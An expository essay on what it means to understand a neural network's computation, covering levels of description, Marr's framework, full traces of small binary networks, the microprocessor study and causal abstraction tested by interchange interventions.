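# What it takes to understand a neural network's computation at different levels of description

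## What a neural network computes and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input list may stand for the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or for the words of a sentence; the output list may give a probability for each possible label or next word. An automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers inside the program, adjusting them until the outputs suit the task. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it, yet the people who build networks commonly say that they do not understand how the networks work. What they lack depends on what counts as a step of the computation, how much detail a description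 should keep, and what "understand" means.

### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

The basic design has stayed the same since the field began, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out: simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, pass numbers to one another along weighted links. A unit, or neuron, receives some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function f:

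a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves others unchanged. Another is the sign function, which gives +1 for a total of zero or more and −1 for a negative total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Computing the layers in order, from input to output, is called the forward pass.

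A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output shows the whole procedure:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

With inputs 1 and 0, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. With inputs 0 and 0, the output is 0. So the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way, since flipping either switch always changes the light. The network needs the bend in the ReLU because no single weighted sum can compute this function. A sum that gives 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when only one of them is 1, must give 2 when both are 1.

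### What designers write and what training supplies

A person can pick the weights of so small a network by hand. For larger ones, training code starts from random weights, runs a forward pass on an example, and scores the output with a loss function, a formula that gives a larger number the further the output lies from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss L would change if that weight changed a little. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

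w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Take a "network" with a single weight w = 1, an input of 2 and a desired output of 6. The output is 2, and the squared error is 16. The derivative of the error with respect to w is −16, so with η = 0.01 the weight rises to 1.16 and the error falls to about 13.5. Training repeats this over a great many examples and for all the weights at once. In a large language model the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word; Griffiths and colleagues put the training text at trillions of tokens and the size of modern networks at anything from millions to trillions of weights.

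Designers write a network's architecture (how many layers there are, which feeds which, what f is), the loss function, and the code that updates the weights and fetches the data. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well enough. Even this network has millions of trained weights. Researchers can read every one of them, record every activation on any input, and rerun the network with any change they like. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

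That conclusion dates from 2019 and is now somewhat too strong, though the basic problem remains. Griffiths and colleagues review later work that links particular components of language models to particular tasks, such as copying earlier text or identifying the indirect object of a sentence. They add that these accounts often fail when the input is reworded in ways a human reader would barely notice.

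### What counts as one step

To follow a computation step by step, you first have to define a step. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) set out the levels of description for a chip that ran early video games. The chip consists of 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, which outputs 1 or 0 according to a fixed rule about its inputs. A few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits. Several of these circuits make an adder for whole bytes, which is part of the unit that does the chip's arithmetic. An engineer explaining how the chip adds two stored numbers will usually describe the arithmetic unit and the registers that hold the numbers, without mentioning transistors.

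A level of description is a choice of which parts and states of a system to name and which to leave out. That choice determines which operations are elementary, meaning that the description doesn't break them into smaller steps. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers may be elementary in a description of a network, but a chip designer would describe it as an elaborate arrangement of gates. A coarser description can treat everything a neuron computes, or everything a whole layer computes, as a single step.

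A description of the same computation can have a few steps or millions, depending on its level. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel images, using three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each and an output for each of the ten digits. One forward pass through this network takes four steps if we count layers, 12,298 if we count neurons, and about 36.8 million if we count each multiplication of an input by a weight. This network is tiny by the standards of current language models.

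### Binary neural networks

The network of Courbariaux and colleagues is a binary neural network, which means that its weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1 when it runs. Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which are finite binary approximations to real numbers, for both. Each neuron in a binary network multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and applies the sign function to the sum. If the inputs are +1, −1, −1, +1 and the weights are +1, +1, −1, +1, then the products are +1, −1, +1, +1, the sum is 2, and the activation is +1.

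The product of two signs is +1 if they match and −1 if they do not, so a single logic gate, the XNOR gate, can compute it. The weighted sum of a neuron with n inputs is therefore 2m − n, where m is the number of matches. In the example, three matches out of four give 6 − 4 = 2. This appealed to Courbariaux and colleagues because they wanted cheap hardware; they were not trying to make networks easier to explain. They report that on one kind of reconfigurable chip, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 of the chip's basic logic blocks, while an XNOR gate takes up one.

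Not every number in the network is restricted to two values. Images enter as 8-bit numbers, and the weighted sums are whole numbers that can run into the thousands. Before the sign function, batch normalisation also rescales each sum, using parameters that are not binary. Training needs finer numbers too. Each update changes a weight by a small amount, which is impossible if the weight can only be +1 or −1, so the training code keeps a real-valued version of every weight, between −1 and +1, and takes its sign for each forward pass. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it would never change anything. The training code therefore passes the derivative through as if the sign function were not there, provided the function's input lies between −1 and +1. The digit network trained this way misread 0.96% of the test images, against 0.94% for a standard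 network without the restriction.

### Marr's three levels

Transistors, gates and adders are related as parts to wholes. Most discussions of understanding in neuroscience and AI use a different way of separating levels, which comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) introduced it with the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the top level, we ask what a machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr explains why a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them by appealing to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order, or if the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the shopper where she started. Marr says that these conditions define addition, but another is needed,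 because a register that returned the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would also satisfy them. Requiring that a one-cent item always raise the bill by one cent rules out that register when prices are in whole cents. Even with this correction, the approach is the same: start from the task and work out which function would serve it, without examining the machine's internal workings.

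The middle level describes how the machine does it, which involves a representation for the inputs and outputs and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost pair first, and carry when a sum exceeds nine, or it might use binary digits and a different carrying rule. Marr stresses that a representation makes some information obvious and the rest hard to see. For example, powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal but not in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of 2. The bottom level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a circuit of transistors, so we would learn little about what the child and the circuit have in common from a complete account of the transistors.

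Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn against confusing these levels with the part-whole kind. An algorithm is not a part of the function it computes in the way that a gate is a part of an adder, and one can ask all three of Marr's questions about the adder alone. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, do something similar with a program that plays Atari games. The goal of the whole program is to get a high score, while the goal of the network inside it that processes the screen image is to produce a compact description that stays the same when objects shift position. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four levels rather than three, with a separate level for the step at which an algorithm becomes committed to particular mechanisms.

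He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an example of a claim about a language model at each level. The claim about the function is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. The claim about the algorithm is that it locates the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. The claim about the implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. Any of these claims could be true while another is false. For example, a model might produce flawless grammar by a method that never locates a subject. Researchers dispute how well Marr's scheme fits trained networks, where "implementation" might mean the neurons or the chips that run them.

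Descriptions at different levels must be connected to form an explanation. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, argues that engineers can understand computers with trillions of components because they can translate between detailed lower-level descriptions and more approximate higher-level ones. This spares them from thinking about all the transistors at once. However, engineers planned that hierarchy, unlike the weights of a trained network.

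### Four things "understanding" can mean

Arguments about whether anyone understands a given network often go wrong because people mean different things by "understand". The staircase network is small enough that we can clearly distinguish four of these meanings.

One way to understand the network is to be able to predict its outputs. A table with four rows is enough for this, and it contains nothing about hidden neurons. No such table is feasible for a large network. Running a copy of the network predicts its outputs perfectly, but nobody learns anything from it, so prediction is interesting only when a person can do it with less work than running the network.

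With the equations, we can also answer what-if questions that the table doesn't cover. For example, the output would be 1 if both inputs were 0.5, and 2 if the second hidden neuron were stuck at zero while both inputs were 1.

A third meaning is the ability to change behaviour on purpose. Changing the output weight from −2 to −1 makes the network output 1 when at least one input is 1, and anyone who knows this can make the change at will. Jonas and Kording mention a related standard from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, that we understand a system when we can fix it. But people can also control a system without much insight into it. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors from their simulated chip one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three of the games they tested, and some of the others stopped only one. These results show how to disable Donkey Kong reliably,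 but the transistors involved do simple, general things, such as helping to add, rather than anything specific to that game. Retraining offers the same sort of control on a larger scale. Lillicrap and Kording think that knowing the training recipe is far more useful for altering a network than having its finished weights, and someone can follow the recipe without knowing what any weight does.

The last meaning of understanding is being able to say why the network succeeds. In the staircase network, h₁ counts the switches that are up, and h₂ measures by how much the count exceeds one. Subtracting twice the excess turns a count of 2 into 0 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. This explains the method, but not why the function suits a staircase, which is the "why" in Marr's top level. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* treats that "why" as a separate explanation from the statement of what a system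 computes. Someone could know every weight of the staircase network, and predict and alter its behaviour, without knowing anything about staircases.

A patient reader can gain all four kinds of understanding of a network with two hidden neurons in a few minutes. For a large network, even complete access to the weights does not obviously give the reader more than the first kind. Would it help to follow the trace, the ordered record of every elementary operation in one run with its inputs and result, and is doing so necessary for understanding? Does it matter whether those operations are binary, such as checking whether two signs match, or floating-point? Is complexity alone enough to make a mechanism opaque to a person, meaning that the person does not know, or cannot take in, what matters for explaining its behaviour?

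## Whether understanding requires tracing every operation

A simple argument leads to the view that nobody understands a network until they have traced it. It has two premises:

- The elementary operations of a network fix its behaviour.
- To understand a behaviour is to know what fixes it.

So anyone who wants to understand the network's behaviour must trace its elementary operations.

Given the weights, the input and a working machine, a network's arithmetic allows only one output, so the operations do fix the behaviour. It doesn't follow that understanding the network requires tracing every operation, because other things fix the output too. In the staircase network, the multiplications and additions fix it, but so do the states of the transistors that perform them and the rule that the output is 1 when exactly one switch is up. Anyone who knows the rule and the two inputs can work out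 the output. If understanding required knowing everything that fixes the output, a person who had traced every multiplication would still have to trace the transistors, and then the electrons. If it required knowing just one such thing, the rule would be enough, and nobody would need to trace anything. The argument for tracing every operation therefore needs a reason to stop exactly at the elementary operations, and an operation is elementary only because somebody chose a description that doesn't break it down further.

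The operations cause the output, while the rule only describes it, which is a good reason to want an account of the mechanism as well as the rule. But that account can be coarse. For example, "One neuron counts the switches that are up, another measures the excess over one, and the output subtracts twice the excess from the count" explains what causes the output without listing any multiplications.

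Interpretability researchers do not usually define understanding in a way that requires tracing every operation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. The definition sets no minimum for how much of the computation a person must have followed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the field's methods as ways of "succinctly explaining" what networks do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) goes further and measures understanding by compression. Someone who has reverse-engineered a system should be able to describe it in a few bits, and storing a simulation of the entire system does not qualify. By that standard, a full trace is close to the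 worst possible result. A defender of tracing can still argue that all these definitions are too weak.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) offer a better diagnosis in *What is Interpretability?*, which is that people confuse explaining with understanding. Suppose we explain an event by deducing it from a general law and some observations. If we replace the law with ten more detailed laws that jointly entail it, the event still follows, so we still have an explanation, but it is harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that neural networks are already explainable, and that complaints about their complexity are really about understanding. A full trace explains the output, which follows from the input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic, but it may not help the reader understand the network.

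Robin Hill has less sympathy for the complaint, writing in a post for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, that "we know exactly how deep learning works". She thinks it seems mysterious only because we expect the nodes of a dog classifier, for example, to stand for features that we would pick out ourselves, such as a wet nose. She is right that the arithmetic is open to inspection, and may well be right that the nodes do not stand for such features. But someone who knows only that the classifier multiplies and adds cannot say what change to a photograph would make it miss the dog without making the change and running the network. So there is still something to learn about how the classifier recognizes dogs, whether or not it uses features we would pick out.

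### Being able to trace, tracing, and taking it all in

Saying that a person can trace a network may mean only that it is possible in principle. Creel (2020) points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that this is true of every program, since one can always follow the path of execution given enough time. But the digit-reading network of Courbariaux and colleagues needs about 36.8 million multiplications for one image. A person who did one a second, eight hours a day, would take about three and a half years to finish that image. At that rate, a trillion multiplications would take about 95,000 years.

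Tracing one run in practice is a stronger achievement than being able to trace it in principle, and taking in the whole trace at once is stronger still. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) includes both in the best-known definition of a traceable model. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once, a property he names simulatability. He explains this as being able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The two requirements differ slightly, because someone with a pencil can work through a hundred-step calculation while keeping only two or three steps in mind at a time.

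Lipton suggests a related distinction between two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the amount of computation in a run. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions that each depend on the last answer, shows the difference. A tree with 20 questions on every path has more than a million endpoints, so nobody could contemplate all of it, but anyone can follow one case through it in a few minutes. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thinks people's abilities are limited enough that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. It follows that no type of model is transparent by nature. A compact neural network can be easier to simulate than a deep decision tree or a weighted sum of thousands of inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the definition, and limits the depth of its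 decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A person can also follow a calculation without knowing what its parts are for. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation. For example, a medical decision tree might split patients by whether their diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which any doctor can interpret. A weight of −1 in a binary neural network is easy to multiply by, but it has no meaning in plain language until somebody works out what its neuron does.

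Philosophers had been discussing much the same problem for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary between people. Humphreys remarks that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include. So his definition does not make every elementary operation relevant, and a process with a billion unexamined steps could be transparent to someone if none of those steps matters for their purposes. Humphreys nevertheless concludes that most processes in computational science are essentially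 opaque, because no human can examine and justify every element of them. This follows only if every element is relevant, which his own example of the proof gives us reason to doubt.

Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines that we know everything about water molecules and have a computer that can follow each one in a glass of water. Weinberg says we would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise in it the properties that interest us, such as turbulence and temperature.

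Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the hardware and data it actually used.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. A trace belongs with run transparency because it records a single run. She therefore objects to Humphreys and Lipton, whose definitions seem to count a model as transparent once a person has stepped from one input to one output. A huge program may have one very short path, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and a person who follows it learns almost nothing about the rest. Requiring the person to follow every path would not solve this, because the possible inputs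 may be infinite in number, and to know that no path is missing, the person would already need to know how the program's parts fit together. Creel grants that a person could predict the output of a fairly small neural network by working out each neuron's response in turn, but they would still not know why it classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

### A complete trace of a small network

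Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Constraints to Causality*, provide a case in which nobody can complain about the length of the trace. Their example is a trained binary neural network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Neuron 1 has input weights −1 and +1, and neuron 2 has +1 and −1. The output neuron multiplies both hidden activations by −1:

h₁ = Sign(−x₁ + x₂)
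h₂ = Sign(x₁ − x₂)
y = Sign(−h₁ − h₂)

Each input is +1 or −1, and Sign gives +1 for a total of zero. One run takes twelve operations. The table gives the result of each operation in two runs that differ only in the second input.

| Operation | Inputs −1 and −1 | Inputs −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: x₁ × (−1) | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: x₂ × (+1) | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: sum | 0 | +2 |
| Neuron 1: sign | +1 | +1 |
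| Neuron 1: activation × (−1) | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x₁ × (+1) | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x₂ × (−1) | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: sum | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron 2: sign | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: activation × (−1) | −1 | +1 |
| Output: sum | −2 | 0 |
| Output: sign | −1 | +1 |

The table shows how changing x₂ from −1 to +1 changes the output from −1 to +1. In neuron 1, the sum rises from 0 to +2, but the sign operation gives +1 for both, so the neuron contributes −1 to the output sum in both runs. In neuron 2, the sum falls from 0 to −2, which flips its activation from +1 to −1 and its contribution from −1 to +1. This raises the output sum from −2 to 0, which the final sign operation turns into +1. The change in the output therefore comes entirely from neuron 2, even though eight of the twelve results differ between the runs, including two in neuron 1.

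Chan and colleagues obtain these traces by translating the network into a Petri net, a mathematical model of processes in which some events depend on others. A Petri net consists of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens, connected by arrows. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. When it fires, it takes a token from each of those places and puts one in each place its arrows lead to. Every value a quantity can have gets its own place, so a token in one place means x₁ is +1 and a token in another means x₁ is −1. A multiplication becomes four transitions, one for each combination of input and weight. Since training has fixed the weight, only two of the four can fire, and the input determines which one does.

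The trace is the order in which transitions fire. The net also shows which operations depend on others. The two hidden neurons can finish in either order because neither uses the other's result, but the output sum must come after both.

Even for such a small network, the complete net has 66 places and 60 transitions, counting the parts that load the inputs. Chan and colleagues compared it with the original network on all four possible inputs, and the outputs agreed every time. They also used a program to search every state the net can reach, and it found none that paired an input with the wrong output. Each search took less than a tenth of a second. They call this a complete check of faithfulness, meaning that the net and the network compute the same function. Their only evidence that the net also matches the network's internal steps is that they built it with one segment per operation. They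 have not proved that the translation works for every binary neural network, and they warn that the number of states to search can grow much faster than the net.

### What the network does, and what the trace adds

Chan and colleagues give the four outputs without naming the function. The output is −1 when the inputs are equal and +1 when they differ. If +1 stands for true, this is exclusive-or, the function that the staircase network computes.

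Neuron 1's sum is x₂ − x₁, which is negative only when x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1. Neuron 2's sum is x₁ − x₂, which is negative only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. Each hidden neuron therefore detects one of the two mismatched inputs and signals it by switching from +1 to −1. If x₁ and x₂ match, neither neuron switches, and the output sum is −2. If they differ, exactly one neuron switches, so the two contributions cancel, the output sum is 0, and the output is +1.

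No line of the trace contains this account. To arrive at it, a person has to compare several runs, notice that each hidden neuron stays at +1 on three inputs out of four, and think of describing the exceptions as mismatches. Someone could correctly verify all 48 operations across the four runs without arriving at it. The account also shows that both hidden neurons matter, whereas the two runs in the table might suggest that only neuron 2 does. If x₁ changes instead of x₂, again starting from −1 and −1, neuron 1 switches, neuron 2 stays at +1, and the output changes because of neuron 1. Chan and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the input they examined. Because the account depends only on which input is greater, it also holds for inputs such as 0.3 and 0.7, for which their Petri net has no places.

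The trace nevertheless contains information that the summary leaves out. The summary "exclusive-or" fits the staircase network too, although that network gets the same results by counting. It also doesn't identify which neuron changed the output for a given input, which an engineer needs to know when looking for the cause of a wrong answer. Suppose a fault holds neuron 2's activation at +1. The network will then give the wrong answer for the input pair (−1, +1) and the right answer for the other three pairs. Anyone who compares a trace of the faulty run with a trace of a sound one will see where the two first differ.

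A less obvious omission is how the sign function treats zero. When the inputs match, both hidden sums are 0, and when they differ, the output sum is 0, so the result depends on Sign(0) for every input. If Sign(0) were −1 instead of +1, all four outputs would be reversed, and the network would detect matches instead of mismatches. When they introduce binary neural networks, Chan and colleagues define a sign function that gives −1 for zero, although their Petri net and traces use +1. A reader who relied on that definition would predict all four outputs wrongly, and would find out why at the first zero sum in the trace.

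### The complete record of a microprocessor

A person can find the pattern in twelve operations by eye. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study worked from a record that was just as complete but far larger. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out from the images how all the transistors connect. A simulator built on that wiring diagram gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and then analysed the data with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

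They also knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn one. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers.

None of the analyses came close to this explanation. Removing transistors one at a time, as described earlier, showed which ones a game needs but not what they do. In recordings, the activity of a few transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as a cell in the visual system might respond to light, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct connection with brightness. A statistical test for which regions of the chip influence which others found some real influences, but in Pitfall it failed to find that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic,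 affects the registers.

The most promising analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these rose and fell with the chip's clock, and another followed the chip's switching between reading from memory and writing to it. But Jonas and Kording could identify them only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

The study is strong evidence that a complete record of a system's elementary states is not enough to understand the system. It is weaker evidence about what people could learn from such a record with better methods. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they simulated only the games starting up, so much of what the processor can do never appeared in the data. They add that removing transistors might have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They also warn against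 generalising too quickly from processors to brains.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, reply that the fault lies partly in removing one element at a time. They took a small neural network that plays Space Invaders poorly, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. They then removed elements in many combinations and calculated each one's Shapley value, the average difference it makes to the score across those combinations. By this measure neuron 0 was the most important in the network. This method is clearly an improvement, but ranking parts by importance doesn't explain how the network plays. To get closer to an explanation, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at what the important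 connections did, and they found two neurons that inhibited themselves and each other.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) instead attributes the gap to the lack of a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. That seems right, though incomplete. An engineer can search a wiring diagram for an adding circuit only if she has some idea what one looks like. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point with a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammers and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. The reader is left to wonder whether she knows how a computer works. None of these critics thinks the microprocessor study lacked data, though they disagree about what it did lack.

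### Understanding a program without its trace

Ordinary programming suggests that understanding a computation does not require tracing every operation. Suppose a programmer writes a few lines that put a shop's customers in alphabetical order, using her programming language's sorting function. She can predict the result for any list, change the program to sort by date of purchase instead, and explain why the shop wants the list sorted. By any of the usual standards she understands her program, though she has never seen the instructions that the processor executes. If she moves the program to a different kind of processor, those instructions will change completely while everything she knows about the program stays true, so her understanding can hardly consist in knowing them. Creel notes that programming languages exist partly to hide such instructions from programmers.

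The obvious reply is that the programmer understands her program only while everything beneath it works as she assumes. Creel gives several examples where that assumption failed or could fail. Python functions for numerical integration accept many types of data and may treat some in ways the programmer does not expect. They still return a number, so she could study her own code line by line without finding the mistake. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map galaxies, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Powerful cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, which corrupts the data however the program is written.

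The exclusive-or network can go wrong in this way too. In many numerical libraries, the sign function returns 0 for an input of 0. A programmer who built the network with that function would have the right weights and equations, but the network would output 0 for every input. Matched inputs would give hidden activations of 0, and mismatched inputs would give activations of +1 and −1, which cancel. Her account of the hidden neurons as mismatch detectors would still be correct.

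These cases show that a higher-level account can fail for reasons it doesn't mention, but not that anyone has to trace every operation. The cosmologists found their errors by comparing the outputs of two packages and then examining the numerical details until the results agreed. The balloon teams use circuits that are less prone to flipped bits and can detect and repair any that occur, so the people analysing the data don't need to think about cosmic rays. For the exclusive-or network, it is enough to check what the sign function does with zero. In each case, somebody needed to know one particular thing about a lower level because there was a fault or a definite risk of one. Tracing every operation would be necessary only if understanding always required knowing everything about the lower level, and no programmer has ever understood a program by that standard.

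The programmer has one advantage over the interpretability researcher, which is that other people designed her sorting function to sort, tested it, and documented what it does. Nobody designed a trained network's weights to follow a particular higher-level procedure, so a researcher who proposes one has to test it against the network, for instance by changing internal values and comparing the effects. Four inputs cover every case for the exclusive-or network, but the digit reader accepts 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, so a researcher must choose which ones to test.

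## When a higher-level description is true of a network

A higher-level account of a network can match all its outputs and still be wrong about how it works. The staircase network and the exclusive-or network of Chan and colleagues compute the same function, but the first counts switches and the second detects mismatches, so the right account of one is false of the other. A stricter test is to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of what this test has to establish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for any system, whether a brain or a neural network, to carry out an algorithm.

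### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The main example in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper is a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
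B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

The output is 1 if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and 0 if one pair matches and the other doesn't. Psychologists use the same task with pictures. If the first pair shows two different shapes and the second shows two different faces, the correct answer is that the pairs are alike. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not yet shown that they can.

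Intervening on a causal model means overriding one of its rules. For example, if we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C is 1 whenever the first pair matches.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its inputs and activations, and its rules are the arithmetic that each neuron performs. Call the network L, for low-level, and the proposed account H, for high-level. We need two translations to compare them. The first, τ, turns the values in the network into values for the variables of the account. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the account. The condition is that

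τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set, where Run gives the values that all the variables take when the model runs. On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the account, and run that. The results must be the same. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition covers the network's ordinary behaviour as well as what would happen if something inside it changed.

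### A ReLU network that implements three XNOR gates

Geiger, Harding and Icard then describe a network that satisfies this condition for the XNOR circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output neuron, and its weights and activations are real numbers. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, a = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way, h₃ + h₄ gives b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron adds the first two of these, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

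y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The translation leaves the inputs as they are. It sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and treats B₂, h₃ and h₄ the same way. It sets C to 1 if y is zero and to 0 if y is positive. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. When every input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the final ReLU | y | C |
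|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

The last two output weights are −0.99. Some text versions of the paper show them as +0.99, which would make the sum in the bottom row +1.98 and C equal to 0, whereas the circuit gives 1.

For these inputs, any weight above −1 and up to 0 would work, so the network could even leave out the subtraction. The subtraction is necessary when the inputs can be other numbers. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0.5), both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so |a − b| is 0.5, which would wrongly indicate that only one pair matches. Subtracting 0.99 × 1.5 brings the sum below zero and corrects the mistake. This matters in the fuller version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues,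 2023), where the inputs are triangles, squares and pentagons, each coded as two randomised numbers.

### An interchange intervention with numbers

Researchers usually test a higher-level description with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some internal values with those from a run on another input, called the source. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

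If the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second differs, so h₄ is 1 and the other three neurons in the first hidden layer are 0. In any source whose last two inputs match, such as (0, 1, 1, 1), h₃ and h₄ are both 0. The intervention sets h₃ and h₄ to 0 while the network processes the base. The corresponding intervention in the circuit sets B₂ to 1.

| | Network | C translated from the network | Circuit |
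|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on (1, 1, 0, 1) | a = 0, b = 1, y = 0.01 | 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |
| Second pair's values taken from the source | a = 0, b = 0, y = 0 | 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, C = 1 |

The network and the circuit agree before and after the intervention. They also agree for every other choice of base and source, because y depends only on a and b, and swapping in values from another 0-or-1 input always produces one of the four cases in the earlier table. For the version with shapes, *Causal Abstraction* relies on a computer check. Three shapes in four positions make 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two.

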